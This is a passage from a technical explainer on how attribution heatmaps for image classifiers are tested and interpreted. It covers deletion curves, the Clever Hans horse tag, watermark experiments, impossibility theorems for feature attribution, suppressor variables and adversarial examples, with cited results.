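To draw a deletion curve, a tester removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, records the classifier's confidence, and repeats this with the next batch until no pixels are left. If the ranking is right, confidence should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, and presents a method that optimizes these areas directly. A high score for that method is therefore less surprising, as it is for the maps that Schinagl and colleagues trained for similar tests.

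The curves depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map that gives the bird 0.51 and the water 0.49 has the same curves as one that gives them 1 and 0. In the two-patch photograph, even the order makes no difference, because confidence goes from 1 to 1 to 0 whichever patch goes first. The test therefore cannot distinguish between the maps in the previous section's table.

A deletion area also means little without a comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps with deleting pixels in random order. On a dataset of semiconductor wafers, the heatmap for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, gave a deletion area of 0.544, which is worse than the 0.508 from random order. For a small vision transformer, attention rollout gave 0.221 and random order gave 0.480. Rollout did well even though its formula contains no class score,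 so a good deletion curve does not show that a map is specific to the predicted class.

Deletion also has the same problem as occlusion, because the tester has to replace the deleted pixels with something. The resulting curve measures how the classifier responds to increasingly strange images, so it is evidence about the original image only if the strangeness itself has little effect on the classifier's output.

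### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of altered images being unfamiliar to the network. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is used to missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on this test.

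Retraining, however, produces a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier relies entirely on the background and a map correctly highlights the water. If the water were removed, the retrained network would learn to recognize the birds, and its accuracy could stay high. The map would then fail the test despite being faithful to the original network. The test measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that the remaining pixels lack, which is useful for studying the dataset but reveals little about how a particular network reached its answer. Shanklin and colleagues exclude retraining from their comparison of tests because it changes the model itself.

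The missing pixels can also reveal the label. If a map marks a bird exactly and the tester fills the area with grey, the new network can learn to recognize the bird-shaped hole. According to Poolpol and colleagues, later work showed that fixed fillings can distort the results. This led to methods such as ROAD, which is designed to keep the altered images close to the kind of data the network was trained on.

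### Stability under small changes

One might expect two nearly identical photographs that get the same label to have nearly identical maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), tested this on about 70,000 images with four methods and four networks. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. They compared maps only when the network's top class stayed the same, because a change of label is a good reason for the map to change.

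FASS averages three measures: SSIM, the rank correlation of all scores, and the overlap between the 100 highest scores in each map. These were the results for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs on which the networks had been trained:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Overlap of top 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
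| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

FASS rescales the correlations in the middle column from the usual range of −1 to 1 onto a range of 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps would score 0.5. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.21. The method's overlap of 0.060 means the original and altered images shared roughly 11 of their 100 highest scores.

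Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from its coarseness. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the lead to its 7 by 7 grid, which smooths out local changes. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so it is wider than the 20-pixel shift. They also found that rotations and shifts disturbed the maps more than noise or brightness did, with average scores of 0.497 and 0.557. But they compared the maps pixel by pixel without rotating them back. If the bird moves and the highlighted area moves with it, the score falls even though the map is right.

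The reported figures for how many pairs kept the same label are inconsistent. No dataset could average more than about 41% based on the highest rate listed for each kind of change, yet the figure for ImageNet is 63.3%. The ranking of the methods, which was the same on all three datasets, is more trustworthy than the comparison between kinds of change.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that a stable method is not necessarily faithful, since it could highlight the same irrelevant pixels every time. A faithful method can also be unstable. In the two-patch photograph, dimming the water from 1 to 0.8 leaves the output at 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, but the derivative for the bird rises from 0 to 0.2 because the classifier now depends slightly on the bird. The gradient map changes from blank to highlighting the bird, and both maps are accurate.

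### Overlap with the labelled object

Many image datasets include a box or outline around each object. The pointing game checks whether the highest score on the map falls inside it. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the object by the total area they cover. Both measures take little computation and are easy to understand.

Tests that compare a map with an outline of the object measure plausibility, because the outline records where a person sees the object, not which pixels the network used. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a faithful map scores badly if the network relies on the surroundings, and an unfaithful map scores well if it highlights the object while the network uses something else. On Waterbirds, a method that always highlighted the bird would score best and would hide the shortcut that people want to find. Shahbodaghkhan and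 colleagues' own method improved pointing-game accuracy on brain scans by 71% over the strongest alternative. That makes it better at finding tumours, but they rightly tested faithfulness separately, using deletion, insertion and randomization.

The outline is better evidence when the task's designer controls what the network can use. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, a network could do well only by using the photograph that determined the label. But the network's accuracy was about 77%, so it may not have used that photograph every time.

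### The horse and the photographer's tag

The best-known success of attribution maps was revealing that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, a term from psychology, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. They studied a deep neural network and an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier statistically summarizes descriptions of small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear formula.

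On horses the two were almost equally good. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, but the other classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked through the dataset and found similar tags, which nobody had noticed before, in about 20% of the horse pictures.

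The evidence so far was a map and a correlation in the data. The map showed the researchers where to look but could not prove that the tag affected the label, so they edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's prediction barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

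The edits would be convincing even if LRP were completely unreliable, because they use only the classifier's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated them on example images, so they do not show how often the tag decided the label. Only a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so the classifier must have recognized many of the rest in some other way.

To see what those were, they computed maps for all the horse pictures and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones, a procedure they call SpRAy. It found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. Applied to the deep network, SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed when they looked at the maps one by one. The network used the uniform blue padding that preprocessing had added at the edges of aeroplane pictures. An edit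 confirmed this shortcut too, since changing the type of padding strongly affected the output.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) later found high relevance on the tag in a VGG-16 network trained on the same dataset, and took this as confirmation that the network relied on the tag. High relevance is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but a map alone is weaker evidence than the network's response to an edited picture. Networks trained on this data do not always learn a shortcut, as Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network shows.

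### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The horse case leaves open whether LRP highlighted the tag because the classifier had learned to use it or because tags stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

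The table shows the area under the ROC curve, times 100. This is the percentage of cases in which the network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing would give 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
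| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark was a reliable clue and fell to 79.0 when it was not. The networks in the second row did about equally well everywhere.

Clark and colleagues then used five methods to make maps for every test image, with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so a value of 2 means the watermark's pixels got twice the average importance. The values below are for images with a watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. Deconvolution is a precursor of guided backpropagation, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are versions of LRP that use different rules.

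| Method | Trained with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Trained with half of each marked | Trained with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without a watermark in the image, the same area scored close to 1 in most cases. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been useful or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how strongly something stands out in the test image and reflect little of what the network learned.

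The experiment is a serious warning, but this conclusion goes too far in some respects. The maps assigned watermarks the most importance in the networks that never saw one in training. That may be correct if a map is supposed to show what affected the output, though it looks absurd if a map is supposed to show what a network has learned. The performance of these networks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The photographs were otherwise the same, so the watermarks must have changed the outputs. A network can respond strongly to something unfamiliar, and a map that highlights it would then be faithful even though we could learn nothing from it about the training data.

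This defence works less well for the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class. Watermarks barely affected their performance, yet their maps gave the watermark nearly as much importance as the maps of networks that had learned the shortcut. The watermark could still have changed individual outputs, since increases and decreases could balance out. Comparing each network's output on the same photograph with and without the watermark would help show whether it did. Clark and colleagues had these pairs of images, but they compared the maps with the training conditions instead of with the change in output.

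The figure of 3% also understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it from test images with and without watermarks. Half of the data therefore came from images with no watermark to highlight, and the large gap between marked and unmarked images inflated the total variation. A rough calculation from their published means and standard errors, using only the marked images, gives about 19% for LRP-αβ and 11% for Integrated Gradients. In the other comparisons they report, which cover all three training conditions, training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation. The maps therefore contain some information about what the networks learned. It shows up in averages over hundreds of images, but the individual values overlap too much for anyone to reliably detect the shortcut from one map.

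Another reason for caution is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every importance score. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels. In a network that treats it as a sign of a dog, each pixel might contribute +0.1 to the "dog" score, for a total of 1. In a network that has learned to disregard it, five pixels might contribute +0.1 and five −0.1, for a total of 0. With absolute values, both totals are 1. Taking absolute values could therefore erase the difference the experiment was designed to detect. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that keeping the signs reversed the verdict on Integrated Gradients, though whether it would do so here is unknown. Clark and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance that did not favour either class, and many heatmaps used in practice discard the signs too.

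Their best evidence that maps depend on something irrelevant comes from a variation on the experiment in which they reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained the networks again. Performance was practically the same. But GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark, where before they had given them more. Integrated Gradients also reversed in two of the three training conditions. For methods with a baseline of 0, the new encoding changes the baseline from black to white, and bright pixels then get little credit for the same reason that a black crow got none before. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution kept highlighting the watermark.

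A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for overall brightness. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

The finding about the horse classifier still holds, because the edited pictures support it independently. LRP also did not highlight the tag in the deep network's map of the same horse picture, so in this case its maps did differ between a classifier that used the tag and one that did not. But when a map highlights a watermark, someone still has to remove the watermark and check whether the label changes.

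### How a test's settings change its result

Poolpol and colleagues examined how much the result of a deletion test depends on the method of removing pixels. They tested seven kinds of map on 116 breast MRI scans, using a vision transformer that classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which excludes the patches from the transformer's computation, so they need no replacement.

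These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout uses gradients to make the attention rollout map specific to a class.

| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
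| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM seems to be no better than a random order with black patches, but it is clearly better with attention masking. Much of the difference comes from the random order itself. Its area is far smaller with black patches because confidence collapsed quickly no matter which patches went first. The "black" that Poolpol and colleagues used was well outside the range of values in the scans, so the transformer was probably reacting to the black patches themselves.

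They consider attention masking the most principled option. It separates the methods more clearly, but that alone does not make it more accurate, and a transformer may never have seen incomplete images in training. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network.

Even with attention masking, the ranking of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout depends on the test and on how much of the curve is counted. The two methods tie over the whole deletion curve. Over the first 30% of patches, which matter most to someone who looks only at the brightest part of a map, rollout scores slightly better, at 0.110 against 0.117 (lower is better). On the insertion test, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scores 0.637 against 0.621. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so the study's 116 scans cannot establish which method is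 more faithful.

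## What can be inferred from importance scores

People usually look at importance scores to draw further conclusions. If the water in the gull photograph scores 0.5, they may conclude that a darker lake would make the classifier less confident, or that a lake is evidence of a waterbird. Neither the claim about the classifier nor the claim about birds and lakes follows from the score, even if the software computed it correctly.

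### Different models with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about claims such as "brightening this pixel slightly would raise the output". It has four premises:

- The scores are complete, so they add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline (or the average output, if there are several baselines).
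- The scores are linear. If the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the score that its own function would give it in isolation.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions. The class has to include functions that behave in whatever way the user is testing for near the image and consist of straight pieces further away.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

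Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. ReLU networks are rich enough because they compute piecewise linear functions, and a large enough network can compute any such function. A black baseline is far from any bright pixel, and black pixels always score 0 with it.

The theorem's conclusion is that no rule for turning such scores into a yes-or-no answer about the pixel is guaranteed to beat guessing. A single pixel is enough to see why. Suppose its value is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, and consider three models whose outputs follow straight lines between the values in this table:

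| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 | −0.4 |

With only one pixel, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Models A and B therefore both get 0.5, although brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's. A user who answers "it rises" 70% of the time when the score is 0.5 will be right about A 70% of the time and about B 30% of the time. These two probabilities add up to 100% whatever percentage the user chooses, so the user would do just as well by ignoring the score and tossing a weighted coin. Conversely, model C is identical to A from 0.8 upwards, but its score is negative.

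The proof for many pixels works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how the model behaves near the image, then adjust the slope of a linear piece further out until the output at the baseline gives the score they want. Linearity lets them do this for one pixel at a time. Any behaviour near the image can therefore occur with any score.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements in the theorem, which instead limits what users can conclude from the resulting scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

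The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It also distinguishes A from B, whose slopes at x = 1 are 0.5 and −1.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a pixel. How small depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. (Their formal statement uses one size of change for a whole class of models, but the proof picks the size for each model separately.) For model B, the slope correctly predicts an output of 0.85 at x = 1.1, but at x = 0 it predicts 2.5, when the true output is 0.5.

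### Tests on trained networks

Scores could still work well on the networks people actually train, despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset, starting from different random weights, and computed scores for 20 test examples per network. For the image datasets, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels.

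One experiment used importance scores to judge, for each feature, whether raising it increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it. The true answers came from changing the feature in 20 steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and running the network at each step.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient to remain a good guide to the effect of larger changes. The results were similar whether they varied the features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

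These experiments are good evidence against reading a single pixel's score as a prediction about that pixel. They are weaker evidence about finding regions, which is what people mostly use attribution maps for. Changing one pixel of a photograph by a tenth of its range hardly affects the output, so there is little for a method to predict. Some of the methods also differed from the versions people usually run on photographs. LIME used slightly noisy copies of the image instead of hiding superpixels, and SHAP hid pixels in groups, which makes its scores for individual pixels coarse. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE.

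### How far the theorem reaches

A more general version of the theorem covers regions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can choose the scores of a whole group of pixels freely while keeping the model's behaviour near the image fixed. The total score of the lake is then no more reliable than the score of one of its pixels. But this result only shows what is possible, not that the scores of regions in trained networks are as poor as those of single pixels in the experiments.

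Another objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A method that was right about every network except a few strange ones would still fall under it. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated an average for a class of models far too small for the theorem to apply. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes at random from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, then at x = 1:

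score = 0.25a − 1

slope = 2a − 1

The score and the slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Errors therefore need not be rare, although real networks are not random parabolas.

The most serious objection is that training does not produce arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training could give networks additional structure that makes scores more reliable, which is why they ran the experiments. They also point out that one obvious kind of structure, a limit on how fast the output can change, is not enough, because the proof still holds with that limit.

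They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, one might check whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, can alter the output by more than 1%. They estimate that, if the output never changes by more than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs on random variations would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the same formula gives over 200 million runs for 20 pixels.

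Such numbers arise because the question covers every possible combination of small changes. Someone who only wants to know how removing the watermark changes the output needs two runs, one with it and one without. The answer is certain for that picture and that replacement but does not extend to other changes.

### Extra knowledge that makes scores useful

Later research examines what a user must know about a model for a score to be informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with every function the model could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone did not.

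By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a known limit on its steepness. They become informative if there is also a known limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose a model has an output of 1 and a slope of −1.5 at x = 1, as model B does, and the user knows the slope never changes by more than 10 per unit of x. The output at x = 1.1 must then be between 0.80 and 0.90, so brightening the pixel by 0.1 certainly lowers the output.

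SHAP follows the same pattern. For decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time, it is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep and informative if their depth has a known limit. Collecting more explanations does not help, because a sufficiently complex function can match any finite number of them and still give any output on other inputs.

Günther and colleagues proved their results only for tabular data, but one of their examples suggests that photographs could be harder still. When two features always had the same value, SHAP was uninformative even for simple step functions, because it depends on the model's output for combinations of values that never occur. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar too. However, their standard is strict, since it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations together could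 make some functions unlikely, which is closer to how an engineer reasons after looking at hundreds of maps. They think post-hoc explanations can still guide exploration and debugging, but are a poor basis for high-stakes decisions unless they come with information about the model's complexity.

People often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is tiny. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP score is 0 for every input that can occur in the data. To fix this, they shuffle the values of each feature independently across the dataset and compute the scores on the resulting mixtures. If a feature scores 0 on all possible mixtures, the model does not depend on it, and a small average over these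 mixtures guarantees that dropping the feature has little effect.

Shuffling feature values works well for tables. Shuffling every pixel independently across a collection of photographs would produce something like static, so the scores would mostly reflect how the classifier responds to static.

### Suppressors: useful features that are unrelated to the label

Even a user who knew exactly how the classifier responds to every feature could still draw the wrong conclusion about the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze an example with two features:

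x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves the signal. The model needs x₂, although x₂ has no relation to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

Something similar could happen in photographs. Suppose a classifier has to tell white birds from dark ones, and x₁ is the brightness of the bird, which depends on both its plumage and the daylight. The brightness of the sky, x₂, depends only on the daylight. Both are relative to an average day. On a bright day, when x₂ = 2, a white bird has x₁ = 3 and a dark bird has x₁ = 1. The sky is equally bright in both pictures, so x₂ alone can't distinguish the birds, but subtracting it from x₁ gives 1 for the white bird and −1 for the dark one.

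For the white bird, the gradient is 1 for the bird and −1 for the sky. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with an average day as the baseline, give the bird 3 and the sky −2. The sky is equally bright above both kinds of bird, and the classifier uses it to correct for the light. But an engineer who saw the sky highlighted on the map might suspect a shortcut like the one in Waterbirds.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the feature it corrects. In a more general version of the example, where the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical, Wilming and colleagues find that the ratio of the best weights is

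w₂ ÷ w₁ = −(correlation of the noise) × (spread of noise in x₁) ÷ (spread of noise in x₂)

If the correlation is 0.9 and x₁ has ten times as much noise as x₂, the unrelated feature has nine times the weight of the informative one.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that popular attribution methods are unfit for many of their usual purposes. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. The gradient, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all violate it, which can have practical consequences. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing an effect of sex from some other measurement. A doctor who rejects a model because it highlights something unrelated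 to the disease may be rejecting a good one. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods perform poorly by this standard.

A score that is faithful to the model should arguably give the sky some importance. If an edit raises the sky's brightness in the photograph of the white bird from 2 to 4, the classifier's output falls from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 4 = −1, and it now labels the bird "dark". A map that gave the sky a score of 0 would hide this dependence. Methods do better on deletion tests when they highlight suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes the model worse. Haufe and colleagues object to this, but it is the correct result if the tests are supposed to measure faithfulness to the model.

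Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right score depends on its purpose. They compare two versions of SHAP: the interventional version, which gives credit only to features that the model uses, and the conditional version, which spreads credit among correlated features. An applicant who wants a different decision from a bank needs to know about the bank's model. When they ranked each loan applicant's features by importance and replaced the top ones with average values, the predicted risk of default fell far more with the interventional ranking. A biologist needs to know about the genes themselves, and the conditional version was better at finding the relevant ones in a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined patients' responses to a drug.

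Conditional SHAP still gives credit to suppressors. In the bird example, suppose that daylight follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The expected output is 0 given only the sky, about 0.64 given only that the bird's brightness is 3, and 1 given both. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives the sky a score of (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18, because the sky is informative once the bird's brightness is known.

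The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, does give the sky 0. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which here is 1 for the bird and 0 for the sky. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by transforming the weights of a local approximation such as LIME. The resulting method, PatternLocal, consistently beat the alternatives on a benchmark with known answers. It is better for finding which features are related to the label, but the ordinary weights are better for predicting how the classifier would respond to the edited sky.

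Looking at features one at a time can also miss information that only combinations of features contain, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. Suppose that two patches are each black or white equally often, and the label depends on whether they have the same colour. Neither patch alone is associated with the label, so both would have to score 0 under the statistical association property, although together they determine the label.

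Haufe and colleagues accept that some users, such as developers who want to remove unused inputs, need to know everything the model uses. The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what a score should measure. Confusion arises when someone computes a score that measures one thing and reports it as measuring the other. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes this in business research, where researchers present findings about how a prediction varies with a feature as findings about the real outcome, usually without acknowledging the change.

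It is unclear how often suppressors affect maps of real photographs. Haufe and colleagues suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target as candidates. Clark and colleagues add that a translucent watermark could be one, since a network might use it to infer what the fur underneath looks like. This was one of several explanations they considered for high scores on watermarks, but their results better fitted the simpler explanation that watermarks stand out.

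A watermark with a high score may be either a suppressor or a shortcut. A suppressor usually helps the classifier on new pictures, while a shortcut fails once the watermark no longer goes with the label. Telling them apart requires the data as well as the map. For something as easy to recognize as a watermark, a good start is to count how often it appears in each class.

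## Counterfactual images: what change would alter the label

A counterfactual explanation uses an altered image that the classifier labels differently to show what change would alter the label. An engineer could use this approach to learn whether replacing the water in the gull photograph with a forest would change the label, which a high importance score for the water does not show. *Explaining in Style* (2021) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that if the image had been x′ instead of x, the output would have been y′ instead of y, where the difference between x and x′ is easy to explain.

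Any photograph of a sparrow in a forest would get a different label from the gull, but it differs from the gull photograph in every respect, so it doesn't isolate what mattered. The usual solution is to look for the closest image with the other label:

minimize distance(x, x′), provided that the classifier gives x′ the label y′

A common distance is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. Euclidean distance works reasonably well for a loan application with a dozen entries, where the explanation might be "an income £3,000 higher", but it fails on photographs.

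### The smallest change is usually invisible

Suppose that the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, each between 0 and 1, and that every weight is either 0.003 or −0.003. The gull photograph has a lead of 4. Now lower each number by 0.01 if its weight is positive, and raise it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. The lead falls by

150,528 × 0.003 × 0.01 ≈ 4.5

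and the label becomes "landbird". Nobody would notice the difference, since 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The Euclidean distance is only about 3.9. Repainting half the picture, with a change of 0.3 in each number there, would give a distance of about 82. A search for the smallest change will therefore choose the invisible one.

Deep networks, like weighted sums, can assign a different label when many pixels change slightly. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. An adversarial example satisfies the formula for a counterfactual and reveals something true about the classifier. But *Explaining in Style* does not count adversarial examples as effective counterfactual explanations, because it requires the difference to be easy to explain. Even when magnified, the difference would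 look to a person like static.

### Networks trained on invisible patterns

It would be easy to dismiss adversarial perturbations as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often exploit patterns that really do help to classify photographs. A feature in their sense is any function that turns an image into a number. It could measure a property people can name, such as furriness, or a pattern that nobody can see. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

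average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

If the first average is 0.5 and an invisible change can shift f by 2 in either direction, the second average is −1.5, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

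One version assigned each new label at random. Another based the new label on the original class, so that dogs, for example, might all be relabeled "cats". The table shows accuracy on normal photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
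| Altered photographs, new label fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, a dog's visible shape perfectly predicted the label "cat". A network that had learned only from visible shapes would call every normal dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network's accuracy was 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it had learned the invisible patterns even though visible ones were available.

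Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as classifiers rely on such patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation in terms of beaks, feathers and lakes leaves out part of what determined the label, and tidying it up only hides the omission. In their view, the problem has to be fixed in training, for example by penalizing a network for relying on anything that a small perturbation can reverse.

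One objection is that some perturbations may be mere glitches. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not carry useful patterns, and a network trained on them learned nothing that worked on normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but their argument only requires that some useful invisible patterns exist. Gabriel Goh also found that, in the version with random labels, a little visible information about the new class leaks into the altered pictures. This leakage accounts for only a small part of the accuracy, and it is a weaker objection to the last row, where the visible evidence points to the wrong class.

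Another objection is that the patterns may not be as alien as they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small fragments entangled with patterns people do recognize, and that they look meaningless only because a perturbation presents them in isolation. If so, a description of the visible features would indirectly cover some of the invisible ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. But people can only do this when the pattern is visible, so the result doesn't apply to the perturbations in the table.

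*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) denies that the patterns are real features. Researchers extracted the features in the datasets under debate from supervised models, which are networks trained on labelled examples. So even if another supervised network can learn from these datasets, that does not show that the patterns would be useful to other kinds of model. But most image classifiers are supervised, so the conclusion that the patterns are real features still holds when explaining them.

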